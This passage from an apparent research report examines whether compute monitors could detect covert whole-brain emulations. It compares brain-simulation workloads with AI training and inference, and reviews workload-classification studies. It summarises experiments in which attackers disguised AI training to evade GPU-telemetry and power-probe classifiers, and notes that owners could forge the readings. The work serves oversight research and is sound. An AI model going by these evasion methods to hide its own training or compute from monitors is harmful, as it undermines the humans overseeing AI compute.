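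By a rough calculation, the run used far less than the processors' full arithmetic speed. Each node's fast memory can deliver about 8 TB a second, and its processors can do about 15 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The run did about 0.17 operations per byte if it used all of that memory bandwidth, and more if it used less, but nobody has published the bandwidth it used. A monitor that measures processor utilisation might show busy chips, while one that counts floating-point operations would show a very low rate.

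In the tests, 4,608 nodes was the smallest machine size with enough memory for the whole model. Those nodes have about 2.7 PB in total, but the model could need much less, because the tested sizes mostly went up by factors of two or four.

Spreading the same model over 18,432 nodes made it run almost four times as fast, at 94% of the ideal speed-up. An operator would therefore have a good reason to use many more nodes than the memory requires, which could leave each node's memory mostly empty. Nearly full memory would be a clue to a brain simulation, but a monitor couldn't depend on it.

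The real-time factor is the time a run takes divided by the brain time it simulates, so a factor of 1,000 means the simulation runs a thousand times slower than a real brain. Feng and colleagues don't state in their text how much brain time they simulated, so we can't calculate CerebroSim's real-time factor. The number of operations doesn't give a useful estimate either. The main loop performed roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would cover about 7 seconds of brain time if each second needs 10¹⁹ operations, or almost 20 hours if each second needs 10¹⁵.

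### A GPU simulation that slowed down as its neurons fired more

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) does report the speed of its model, the Digital Brain. This is the 14,012-GPU simulation, which ran on 3,503 nodes and has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Its real-time factor was 65 when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 at 15 times a second and 118.8 at 30.

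The model's large-scale layout comes from scans of one person, the paper's corresponding author. The software draws individual connections at random, using probabilities estimated from the scans. Lu and colleagues tuned a smaller version with 200 million neurons to match recordings of the same person's brain activity, then used those settings to build the full-size network.

In each round, a GPU updates its neurons and copies their spikes to its node's CPU for sending. Meanwhile, it delivers spikes to target neurons on the same GPU. It then waits for the remaining spikes from other GPUs, which travel through the sending node's CPU, over the network, and through the receiving node's CPU. All nodes finish a round before any of them starts the next.

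The Digital Brain has no synaptic delays, so unlike CerebroSim, it can't send spikes early. Its GPUs exchange spikes once per millisecond of brain time. At a real-time factor of 65, that is once every 65 milliseconds, or about 15 times a second, falling to about 8 times a second at the highest firing rate. Network traffic should pulse at these rates, and power draw probably does too, though Lu and colleagues didn't measure either pulse. A meter that reported once a second would average out the pulses and show a fairly steady load.

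The run was 1.8 times slower with roughly four times as many spikes, so the length of a round depends on how active the simulated brain is. A monitor could in principle look for this variation, since an AI training job usually processes batches of the same size and repeats nearly the same work at every step.

The firing rates also give a rough estimate of how much memory bandwidth the GPUs used. At 7 spikes a second, the run delivered about 370 million spikes to synapses per GPU in each second of real time. If every delivery moved 8 bytes, that would use less than 1% of each GPU's 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Even at 100 bytes, it would use under 5%. These figures leave out the neuron updates and average over GPUs with very uneven loads, but they still suggest that the chips spent much of their time waiting, either for spikes or for scattered pieces of data. Lu and colleagues name spike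 communication and memory access as the main overheads.

In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the work, Wang and Aimone (2024) similarly write that updating each neuron is straightforward, but communication between neurons quickly comes to take more resources. They also say that the run used about a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine, which can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. That figure seems to refer to the cluster's theoretical peak of 151 petaFLOP/s. The program's actual arithmetic rate was probably much lower, as it was on LineShine.

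### A mouse cortex in much finer detail

The third simulation has far fewer neurons and uses far more computing on each. Researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to model a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. In its press release, Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications (2025) describes 86 connected brain regions and 15 types of ion channel, the pores that let electrical current through a cell's membrane. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments, and that the full-scale run took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second.

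The full Fugaku run used 145,728 nodes, with about 62 neurons on each node, or little more than one per processor core. A LineShine node held 4.7 million much simpler neurons. Feng and colleagues give an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for the Fugaku run. At that speed, with 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, each neuron took up to 26 million operations per simulated millisecond, compared with 4 to 40 for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

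The estimated rate for the Fugaku run is less than 2% of what GeekWire's figure for the whole machine would imply for that many nodes. A much higher rate might be expected, because each neuron involves so much computation and the simulator, Neulite, uses the processors' vector units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The available accounts don't explain the gap. Arithmetic use was low for both the simple model on LineShine and the detailed one on Fugaku, though the two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because one is relative to a theoretical peak and the other to a published speed for the machine.

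The balance between computing and communication probably differs between detailed models and networks of point neurons. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* identifies spike communication as the main bottleneck for large point-neuron networks, and contrasts them with detailed models, which must solve many equations for every neuron. Wang and Aimone speculate that adding dendrites and learning could eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses. A network monitor would then have less traffic to analyze, because a detailed model sends fewer spikes per hour of computing.

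### The simulator shapes the traffic too

Two programs can run the same brain model and produce quite different traffic. Most brain simulation programs use the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard set of functions for sending data between processes. A programmer can use point-to-point messages, which go from one process to another, or collective operations, in which a whole group of processes exchanges data at once.

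The ordinary version of NEST assigns neurons to processes in turn, so each process gets an even share. This balances the load if the network is fairly uniform. The processes pack their spikes into buffers and all exchange them in a single collective operation. Because the assignment scatters neighbouring neurons across the machine, an observer can learn little from the traffic between processes about how the brain's regions connect.

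NEST's GPU version can place each brain region on its own GPU. In one test, its developers simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex this way on 32 GPUs, using point-to-point messages. The model had 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and simulations took on average 15 times as long as the activity they simulated. The traffic between two GPUs follows the connections between two areas of the cortex, which are uneven. For a more uniform random network, the developers used collective operations instead. Run times for the macaque model also varied between trials, and the developers suggest that changes in its spiking activity may be the reason.

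The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used another collective method, in which every process receives the spikes of all the others and ignores those it doesn't need. Feng and colleagues tested CerebroSim with this kind of exchange and found that their own method, which sends each process only the spikes it needs, improved performance by 59% to 262%. Their method saved time on both communication and filtering.

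The Digital Brain's software puts neurons that communicate heavily with each other on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half. It also sorts the GPUs into groups, and a message to another group first goes to a "bridge" GPU that passes it on. This reduces the number of messages to roughly its square root, so a GPU that might otherwise exchange data with thousands of others would exchange it with about a hundred.

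Other programs time their communication differently. MONET exchanges spikes at intervals of half the shortest delay in the model, so that messages can travel while the processors compute. CORTEX gives each process a separate thread only for communication.

The method in *OACM* goes further and lets processes run ahead for several steps before they synchronise. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neurons to an earlier state, recalculates, and sends an "anti-spike" to cancel any spike it had sent in error. In simulations of a marmoset brain on up to 174 nodes, the method was up to 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX and over 22.6 times as fast as NEST.

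All of these changes make a simulation faster, and several also weaken the pattern a monitor might look for. Bundling hides the small messages, and sending spikes early smooths the pulses. An operator would have reason to do both for speed alone. A detection rule based on one simulator's traffic could easily miss another's.

### How other workloads compare

The table compares brain simulation with five other common uses of large computers. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Every entry is marked M for a measured or reported figure, or I for an inference from how such programs generally work.

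R marks a rating from *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026). Cruzes works for the network equipment maker Ciena but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, and describes the ratings as relative comparisons rather than measurements.

| Workload | Arithmetic intensity | Messages | Power profile | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation, point neurons | Low (I) | Small and irregular, 357 bytes on average in CerebroSim before bundling (M) | Below the chips' maximum, with rapid pulses (I) | About 50 minutes for CerebroSim's main loop (M) |
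| Brain simulation, detailed neurons | Higher per neuron (M), unknown per byte | Collective exchange of all spikes on Fugaku (M) | Fairly steady (I) | Up to 32 seconds per second of brain time on Fugaku (M) |
| AI training | High (I) | Large and regular (I), very high network demand (R) | High and bursty (R) | Days to months (I) |
| AI inference | High while reading a prompt, low while writing an answer (I) | Mostly regular (I), high network demand (R) | Sustained (R) | Continuous service (R), seconds to minutes per request (I) |
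| Molecular dynamics | Medium (I) | Fairly small and regular, mainly between neighbours (I) | Steady (I) | Hours to weeks (I) |
| Weather modelling | Low to medium (I) | Medium-sized and regular, mainly between neighbours (I) | Repeats on a schedule (I) | Minutes to hours (I) |
| Graph analytics | Very low (I) | Small and irregular (I) | Uneven (I) | Seconds to hours (I) |

AI training should be the easiest workload to tell apart from a brain simulation. Thousands of accelerators multiply large matrices, then combine their results in big transfers that repeat the same pattern. Cruzes attributes the rapid swings in a training cluster's power draw to this collective communication. The processors in a brain simulation also work in step, but they do little arithmetic between exchanges and send much less data in each message.

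Like a brain simulation, molecular dynamics, which calculates how atoms move, and weather modelling advance a physical system in small time steps and exchange data at every step. But atoms mostly affect nearby atoms, and a block of air mostly affects the blocks next to it, so each process sends data to the same few neighbours. A neuron can connect to the far side of the brain, and the set of neurons that fire changes at every step.

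Weather models also tend to run to a timetable. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, RIKEN demonstrated a system that issued a new rain forecast every 30 seconds using Fugaku, a supercomputer RIKEN helped develop. RIKEN also presented a simulation of a whole human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, run on the same machine. Someone who knew only which computer a program was using, and how much of it, couldn't tell whether the program was a weather forecast or a brain simulation.

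The closest match in the table is graph analytics, which follows links through large networks such as social contacts or web pages. A brain model is also a large network, and delivering a spike means following the links from one neuron to others. Both workloads access scattered locations in memory, do little arithmetic and send small messages to unpredictable places. Feng and colleagues expect their techniques to help with other "irregular and graph-like workloads", including sparse AI models and simulations of many interacting agents. A monitor might be able to tell the two apart because a brain simulation repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs, while a typical graph search spreads out from a starting point and then stops. Some graph programs also repeat a fixed cycle and would be harder to distinguish.

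AI inference may be a more important source of confusion, because data centres run so much of it. When a language model writes an answer, the chips reread its stored parameters for each new piece of text. They do little arithmetic per byte read unless they are serving many users at once. The parameters take up a lot of memory, and the load can continue for as long as the service runs.

An inference service and a brain simulation could look much alike on a dashboard that showed only power, memory in use and processor utilisation. Network traffic would be more useful, since an inference service with a fixed layout tends to send similar amounts of data along the same routes, while the spikes in a brain simulation take different routes from one step to the next. A monitor would need to measure traffic between nodes to detect this, and the difference would be harder to spot if the simulator bundled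 its messages.

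## How well can monitors tell one workload from another?

Software can recognise many computing jobs from external signs, and its developers often report accuracy above 95%. Their tests cover scientific benchmarks, cryptocurrency mining and AI. None of the studies below names a brain simulation among its test programs, so applying their accuracy figures to emulations is extrapolation.

### Recognising known programs

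Supercomputer centres want to know what their users run, partly because some users misuse the machines. In 2014, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a supercomputer owned by the US National Science Foundation. File names are little help in identifying a program, since users can choose any name they like.

Sean Peisert of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed a method that logs a program's calls to the Message Passing Interface and infers the type of computation from their pattern. Whalen and colleagues later refined it. Of the signals in this section, this one is closest to what a monitor would need for brain simulations, because their irregular message traffic sets them apart from most other workloads. But the logging tool can slow a program by up to 5% and works only if someone builds it into the program, as Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Taxonomist*, so anyone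 hiding an emulation could leave it out.

A monitor can collect power readings without the user's help. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to identify programs from the electrical current flowing into one rack of 36 nodes, which a single sensor recorded 120 times a second. They ran the experiments between 2015 and 2017, and nobody was trying to hide anything. They recorded each of 12 benchmarks that mimic scientific software 50 times, then trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer.

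A classifier's precision is the share of its identifications that are right, and its recall is the share of a program's actual runs that it finds. Copos and Peisert report precision of up to 97% and recall of 95%, even with other programs running on the rack.

The results varied widely between programs. Two of the 12 benchmarks had runs too short to include. On six of the other ten, the classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.85. The classifier found every run of a sorting benchmark, but only 17% of the jobs it labelled as sorting were sorting jobs. It found just 3% of the runs of the conjugate gradient benchmark.

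Those two failures suggest that brain simulation may also be hard to recognise, because both benchmarks access memory irregularly, much as a simulator does when it delivers spikes. But irregular memory access may not have caused the failures. The current in the conjugate gradient runs had no visible pattern for a classifier to learn, whereas the Digital Brain's power draw probably pulses 8 to 15 times a second, slowly enough for this sensor to record, so the Digital Brain might be easier to recognise.

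Copos and Peisert simulated crowded racks by adding separate recordings together, since the currents of separate nodes add up. Average accuracy fell as they mixed in more programs, but the method still identified one demanding benchmark with precision and recall of about 93% when ten others were mixed in. The method works best on compute-heavy jobs. A human brain emulation would be one, and it might have many racks to itself.

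Ates and colleagues used far more data, collecting 721 readings per second from each node of a 52-node machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The readings covered memory, processors and the network. They tested their method on 11 benchmarks, several cryptocurrency miners, a password cracker and six months of ordinary jobs, and report an F-score above 95%. They also tested an earlier method that used only power, and found it insufficient for a diverse set of programs. A monitor that measured only power use would probably have the same difficulty identifying a brain simulation.

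In *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021) later recognised the same benchmarks from much less data. They averaged one memory metric from each node over the second minute of the run, rounded it and looked it up in a table of past runs. The F-score was again above 95%, but they tested only 11 programs and don't know whether the fingerprints would stay distinct in a larger set. One benchmark also had different fingerprints for different inputs. An emulation's memory use would change with the number of synapses, the level of detail and the number of machines, so one fingerprint probably wouldn't cover every version.

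### Programs the classifier has never seen

Copos and Peisert's classifier can identify only the programs in its training data. They don't consider this a critical limitation, because at many centres 10 to 50 applications make up 60% to 80% of the workload. That reasoning works for an operator who wants to know what most users are doing, but not for someone looking for a secret emulation, which would be in the rest of the workload.

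An ordinary classifier gives every job one of the labels it was trained on, however poor the fit. Open-set recognition adds the label "unknown". Ates and colleagues do this by training a separate random forest for each program and counting how many of its trees classify a job as that program. If the count is too low in every forest, they label the job unknown.

The hard part is choosing the threshold. *Accurate Open-set Recognition for Memory Workload* (2022) describes a method that first picks the likeliest known type of workload and then reconstructs the sample from patterns typical of that type. If the reconstruction error is too large, the sample counts as unknown. The limit for each type is

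μ + α × σ,

where μ is the average error for training samples of that type, σ is their standard deviation, and α is a setting the operator chooses. A high α means that fewer familiar workloads come out as unknown, but more unfamiliar ones pass as familiar. A low α does the opposite.

Even a good open-set classifier, which can flag jobs that fit no known group, might put an emulation in a familiar one. In *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 jobs that ran in 2021 on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They had no labels for the programs, so they grouped the jobs by the shape of their power use over time. Their classifier then identified unknown power profiles with over 85% accuracy. A profile counts as unknown if its power curve is unfamiliar, whatever program produced it.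 If an emulation's curve looked like those in an existing group, the classifier would assign it to that group.

Comparing program files also misses some applications that weren't in the training data. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, used 5,333 files from 92 scientific applications and kept 19 of the applications out of the training data as unknowns. When their classifier labelled a file unknown, it was right 92% of the time, but it missed 25% of the unknown files (about 213 of 852). A labelling mistake put one application in both the known and unknown groups, which explains some of the misses, but that application had only 36 files in the unknown group. To use this method, a cloud provider would also need access to customers' programs, which providers typically don't have.

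The label "unknown" would also cover many harmless jobs. Researchers constantly write new software, and operators would have to investigate each unfamiliar program to learn whether it was an emulation. A classifier could instead be trained on existing brain simulations, which would at least give it related examples, but even if it recognized such simulations perfectly, it would flag every lawful one that neuroscientists run.

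### Telling AI training from everything else

AI governance researchers have studied the narrower question of whether a given chip is training an AI model. Earlier researchers had already distinguished AI from other computing when nobody disguised the jobs. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), for instance, released monitoring logs from known workloads for others to build and compare classifiers.

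Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, went further and let an adversary try to fool the classifier. They used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, sampled once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are (two readings)
- how much memory is in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two readings)
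- data sent to and received from the host computer (two readings)

The experiments consisted of 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these, 867 were AI training (nearly half of them disguised), 352 were AI inference, and 185 were other kinds of computing. The classifier, a random forest of 400 trees, calculated 166 statistics from each short window of readings. With 30-second windows, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training (the false-positive rate).

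Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new runs of undisguised jobs. That is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. All the disguised jobs were training jobs, so every false alarm must have come from an undisguised job. Perhaps the two figures come from classifiers with different training data, and including disguised jobs in that data made false alarms more common. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

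The non-AI runs included Fourier transforms, simulations of many interacting bodies, cryptocurrency mining, graphics and video processing, and idle chips. The paper mentions no brain simulation, though it doesn't itemise 14 miscellaneous runs and its appendix lists only the disguises. The classifier's correct answer for a brain simulation would be "not training", the same as for rendering a film or an idle chip.

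In a side experiment, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity could separate AI training from other AI workloads. Of the 286 configurations that weren't training, 101 (35%) fell within the range for training. They concluded that a monitor has to look at how the readings change over time. A monitor that tried to spot brain simulations by their low arithmetic intensity could well confuse them with graph analytics and some AI inference, which also have low arithmetic intensity.

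All nine readings pass through software that the machine's owner controls, so an owner could forge them unless the chip protected them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) study timing tests for cases where neither the host computer nor the chip can be trusted. These tests measure how heavily a GPU is being used but don't identify the program.

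An inspector could also bring a separate instrument, such as a current probe. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded five seconds at a time, at ten million samples a second. They made 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second.

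Apart from the idle chip, each non-AI workload in that study repeats one basic operation. Brain simulators also rely on several of these operations, such as reading and writing at random places in memory or multiplying by a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros). A brain simulation might therefore be classified as non-AI too, but nobody has tested that, and a real simulation also alternates between several operations and waits for other machines.

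The probe study also didn't test text generation, the kind of AI inference most likely to be confused with brain simulation. Its language models only processed prompts, so the 97% result doesn't show how well a probe would distinguish text generation from a brain simulation.

### Detecting disguised jobs

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which an attacker invented new ways to hide training and a defender retrained the classifier. The attacks fell into 20 families. The table shows what share of disguised training the classifier detected, depending on which disguises it had been trained on. In round 5 the attacker knew how the previous round's classifier worked.

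| Round | No disguises in the training data | Other disguises, but not this one | This disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, attacker knows the classifier | not measured | 43–87% | 100% |

On average, the classifier detected 95.2% of training workloads disguised in ways it had not seen before, or 92.2% with round 5 included. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% for this test, but that is the accuracy on the whole data set. Training spread over several GPUs was the hardest to hide, because the data exchanged between chips gives the classifier additional signals.

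Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage. Training a model on a piece of text takes a forward pass, which inference also needs, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. An attacker can shift the energy use around or train less, but can't train the model without the backward pass. A monitor can't calculate the ratio directly because it has no measure of how much text a chip has processed. They argue that effective disguises slow training down so much that the disguises become uneconomic for the largest models.

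Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. Their classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, even without examples of the disguise in use. Under the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters raised this to at least 98%. The rule works because every training run has to update parameters.

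These results support the claim that training is hard to hide, at least on the hardware tested. Rahman and Tajdari used single machines with up to eight GPUs, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. Both teams invented the disguises themselves, so a determined attacker might find better ones.

### Why the results don't carry over to emulation

A defender knows that every training run has a backward pass and parameter updates, but no comparable feature is known for emulation. An emulation has to update its neurons and deliver spikes, but the energy this takes depends heavily on the level of detail, so nobody can name an amount of energy, or a ratio to another workload's energy, that would identify a job as an emulation.

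Large, long-lasting memory use and irregular traffic are more stable signs, but neither is unique to emulation. Someone may still find a feature that every emulation must have and few other programs share. The classification studies above weren't designed to find one.

The lack of examples also makes disguise a bigger problem. In the table above, the classifier detected every disguise in its training data and usually did well on similar ones. With no disguises in its training data, it detected anywhere from none to all of the disguised training runs. A monitor for emulations would be worse off, because it would have no undisguised emulations to learn from either. Developers could disguise existing brain simulations and train the monitor on those, but it is unclear how well this would transfer to emulations.

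Slowing a workload down to hide it is expensive for a company racing to train a large AI model. Someone secretly running a person's emulation might accept half the speed, since the emulated person might not notice.

The findings on multi-GPU training are more encouraging for monitoring. If exchanges between chips make large training runs easier to recognise, an emulation spread over thousands of accelerators might be easier to recognise too. This is a guess, because the chips in the AI experiments exchanged data in much larger and more regular transfers than an emulation's spikes would produce.

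### Ten emulations in a million jobs

Suppose a monitor checks a million jobs, ten of which are emulations, and has the 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for AI training. It would wrongly flag about 30,600 jobs and correctly flag at most ten. A million jobs is a modest number, since Summit's scheduler alone logged about 1.6 million in 2021, according to Karimi and colleagues.

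The monitor would wrongly flag 3.06% of the 999,990 innocent jobs:

0.0306 × 999,990 ≈ 30,600 false alarms.

Even if the monitor caught all ten emulations, only about one alarm in 3,060 would be genuine. At an hour per alarm, one investigator would need about 18 years of full-time work to check them all. Judging an alarm without considering how rare the target is is called the base-rate fallacy, and Copos and Peisert mention it as a serious problem for systems that look for unusual behaviour in computer networks.

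The example borrows a figure from a different task, so the true rate could be much better or worse. But the program-file study leads to a similar number. Jakobsche and Ciorba's figures imply that their classifier wrongly labeled about 3% of the familiar files as unknown. Still, 92% of the files it labeled unknown were unknown, because such files made up almost a third of the test set. If only ten files in a million were unknown, the same classifier would catch seven or eight of them and raise roughly 31,000 false alarms.

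The 3.06% also appears to be a rate per 30-second window, and an hour-long job has 120 windows. If errors in different windows were independent, a monitor that flagged a job after one suspicious window would flag about 98% of non-target hour-long jobs. A monitor that required most windows to look suspicious would almost never flag one. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a job that resembles the target in one window probably resembles it in the next. The rate per job could therefore be almost any value, and Rahman and Tajdari don't report it.

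If the first check raised 30,600 false alarms, a second check would have to clear nearly all of them. For half of the remaining alarms to be genuine, it could wrongly confirm no more than ten of them, or one in 3,060. For nine in ten to be genuine, it could wrongly confirm only about one in 27,500. Both figures assume that the second check never misses an emulation.

Several weaker checks could together achieve the same result if their errors were independent. The table assumes that each check catches 90% of the emulations and wrongly flags 3.06% of the other jobs that reach it.

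| Checks in a row | False alarms left | Emulations still flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,600 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 936 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 29 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |

Four checks would leave a manageable list but miss about a third of the emulations. The checks would also have to rely on quite different evidence. A graph program might look like an emulation in both the power and memory readings from the same chip, so passing both checks would mean little. Network traffic would provide more independent evidence, as would asking customers what they are running, though customers can lie.

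Monitors could reduce false alarms more simply by looking only at very large jobs. If a thousand of the million jobs were big enough to hold a human-scale emulation, a 3.06% error rate would produce about 31 false alarms, few enough to investigate by hand. But this would miss an emulation that someone had split into smaller jobs across providers.

Showing that a monitor is accurate enough would also be difficult. If ten in a million jobs are emulations, a monitor needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 or lower to raise no more false alarms than correct ones. By a standard statistical rule, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 jobs that aren't emulations, with no false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari had 537 runs that weren't training. Even if none of those had caused a false alarm, that would show only that the rate was below about one in 180.

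## Would a future emulation keep that pattern, and would the pattern show a person?

Brain simulations so far have needed a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic they do, and have sent small, irregular messages that depend on which neurons fire. A monitor could use that pattern to find emulations only if emulations shared it. The definition of an emulation doesn't guarantee this, because programmers could reproduce the causal processes inside a brain with very different patterns of memory use and traffic.

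There is little evidence. CerebroSim provides a few measurements of newer software, and the makers of brain-inspired computers publish their machines' capacities. Any claim about how an emulation would behave on that software or those computers is extrapolation.

### Simulators that smooth their own traffic

CerebroSim bundles spikes that share a next stop and sends many of them before they are due. It sends the bundles along fixed routes and fills each packet as close to a set maximum size as it can. Someone watching the network would probably see a stable set of senders and receivers exchanging packets of similar size, which is closer to an AI service's traffic than raw spike messages would be. The amount of traffic would still rise and fall with the simulated brain's activity.

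Other simulators could adopt the same method, because Feng and colleagues have packaged it as a separate library. It runs fastest on a low-level interface to the network hardware. It also works with ordinary MPI, but was 19% to 35% slower that way in their tests.

The method hides communication time only while the processors have enough other work to do. In a model of half the brain, going from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes kept 93% of the ideal speed-up. At 18,432 nodes the figure fell to 71%, because the calculations no longer took as long as the messages. An emulation that had to run as fast as a living brain might need to spread its neurons just as thinly. Its processors would then wait for spikes, which a monitor might notice. An operator could avoid this by running the emulation more slowly.

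### Replacing neurons with learned approximations

Learned approximations would change the pattern more. A programmer trains an artificial neural network to predict what a neuron or a whole brain region will do next, then runs that network instead of the biological equations. Zanichelli and colleagues write that large networks trained directly on recordings could in principle capture dynamics that conventional equations leave out.

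Networks like these mostly multiply matrices. Each weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and occupies two bytes in a 16-bit format. A network used for a single neuron therefore does about one operation for each byte it reads. If many neurons of the same type share a network, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 300 neurons, it does about 300 operations per byte, which is roughly where arithmetic rather than memory starts to limit an H100's speed. (This leaves out the neurons' inputs and outputs, which the chip also has to read and write.) A monitor that looked for low arithmetic intensity would miss such a program.

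The effect on network traffic depends on how much the approximation replaces. If it replaces only the neurons, the program still has to deliver spikes through individual synapses, so the scattered memory reads and irregular messages remain. If it replaces whole regions, the weights replace the wiring inside each region, and the regions could exchange same-sized blocks of numbers at every step. That would look much like AI inference, and a classifier trained on AI jobs would probably label it as inference.

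Nobody has enough recordings to build such a model of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that a highly predictive model of even the worm *C. elegans* would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. But a developer who already had a detailed emulation could run it to produce training data, and might want to because the approximation could need much less compute to run.

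A model that replaced whole brain regions might not count as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues rank networks of non-spiking units below point neurons, and their minimum standard calls for at least point neurons. A law that used their criteria wouldn't cover such a model, so a monitor enforcing that law wouldn't need to detect it. If lawmakers instead protected any working copy of a person, however it worked inside, the monitor would have to distinguish that copy from ordinary AI services.

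Preparing an emulation could also resemble AI training. Some newer simulators can calculate how each parameter affects the mismatch between simulated and recorded activity, then adjust the parameters by gradient descent, the method used to train modern AI models. Zanichelli and colleagues think the amount of compute this fitting requires varies too much to estimate. A classifier built to detect AI training might well mistake a large fitting job for it.

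### Chips built for spikes

Neuromorphic computers copy some features of the brain in hardware. Sandia National Labs, which has owned one called Hala Point since early 2024, says the chips combine memory with processing and compute in response to events such as spikes. Hala Point holds 1,152 of these chips in a box the size of a microwave oven.

Two newer machines are candidates for the largest neuromorphic computer. SpiNNcloud began operating in Dresden in April 2025 with 35,000 chips, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). It can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time, according to the abstract of its developers' NEST Conference talk, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025). eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* describes SpiNNcloud as a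 half-size version of the planned system.

Zhejiang University unveiled the rival machine, Darwin Monkey, in August 2025. It has 960 chips and supports over 2 billion neurons, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). Live Science's headline, *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*, ranks it first, but TU Dresden's *Dresden Science Night 2026* (2026) still claims that rank for SpiNNcloud, which has the higher stated neuron count.

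The table compares a human brain with the maximum capacities stated by these machines' makers and operators. These figures are not measurements of brain models that people have run.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNcloud | up to 5 billion | no figure found | – |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 |
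| Human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | about 1,160 |

Neuron counts make these machines look closer to a brain than they are. Darwin Monkey has nearly as many neurons as a macaque, but only about 50 synapses per neuron. It would take 43 Darwin Monkeys to match the number of neurons in a human brain, but about 1,000 of them, containing 960,000 chips in total, to match the number of synapses.

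Zhejiang University puts the machine's typical power use at 2,000 watts, so 1,000 machines would draw 2 megawatts. The 2,800 Rubin GPUs that could store the same number of synapses would draw about 7 megawatts, based on NVIDIA's figure for its entire 40,000-GPU site. Both estimates scale published figures in proportion to the number of machines or GPUs. They suggest that neuromorphic hardware could reduce the power several-fold, but the operator would still need far more chips than any neuromorphic machine contains today.

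An emulation on such hardware would probably still send small, irregular messages. SpiNNaker2, the chip in the Dresden machine, has a network designed to send each spike as a packet to many destinations at once. But monitors designed for GPU clusters might not detect such messages. In Hala Point, the messages stay inside one box, and the classifiers that use NVIDIA's readings would have no input data.

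Rules for AI chips might not cover this hardware either. A definition based on arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth could exclude chips that are efficient because they do less arithmetic, though one based on use might include them because they also run ordinary AI. Intel says its Hala Point system runs deep learning on video and speech, and SpiNNaker2 has circuits that speed up deep networks. Owning a neuromorphic machine is therefore weak evidence of running a brain model.

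The large machines are at least few and well publicised. SpiNNcloud Systems, a Dresden company that sells SpiNNaker2 machines, has supplied Sandia with one for 150 to 180 million neurons. SpiNNcloud (2025) reports that another, for over 393 million, went to THOR, a shared research project in the United States. heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud* reports that the company also rents out up to 656,640 cores through the cloud. That is about an eighth of the number in Dresden, and far too few for a human brain.

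### The same program can run a person or a random network

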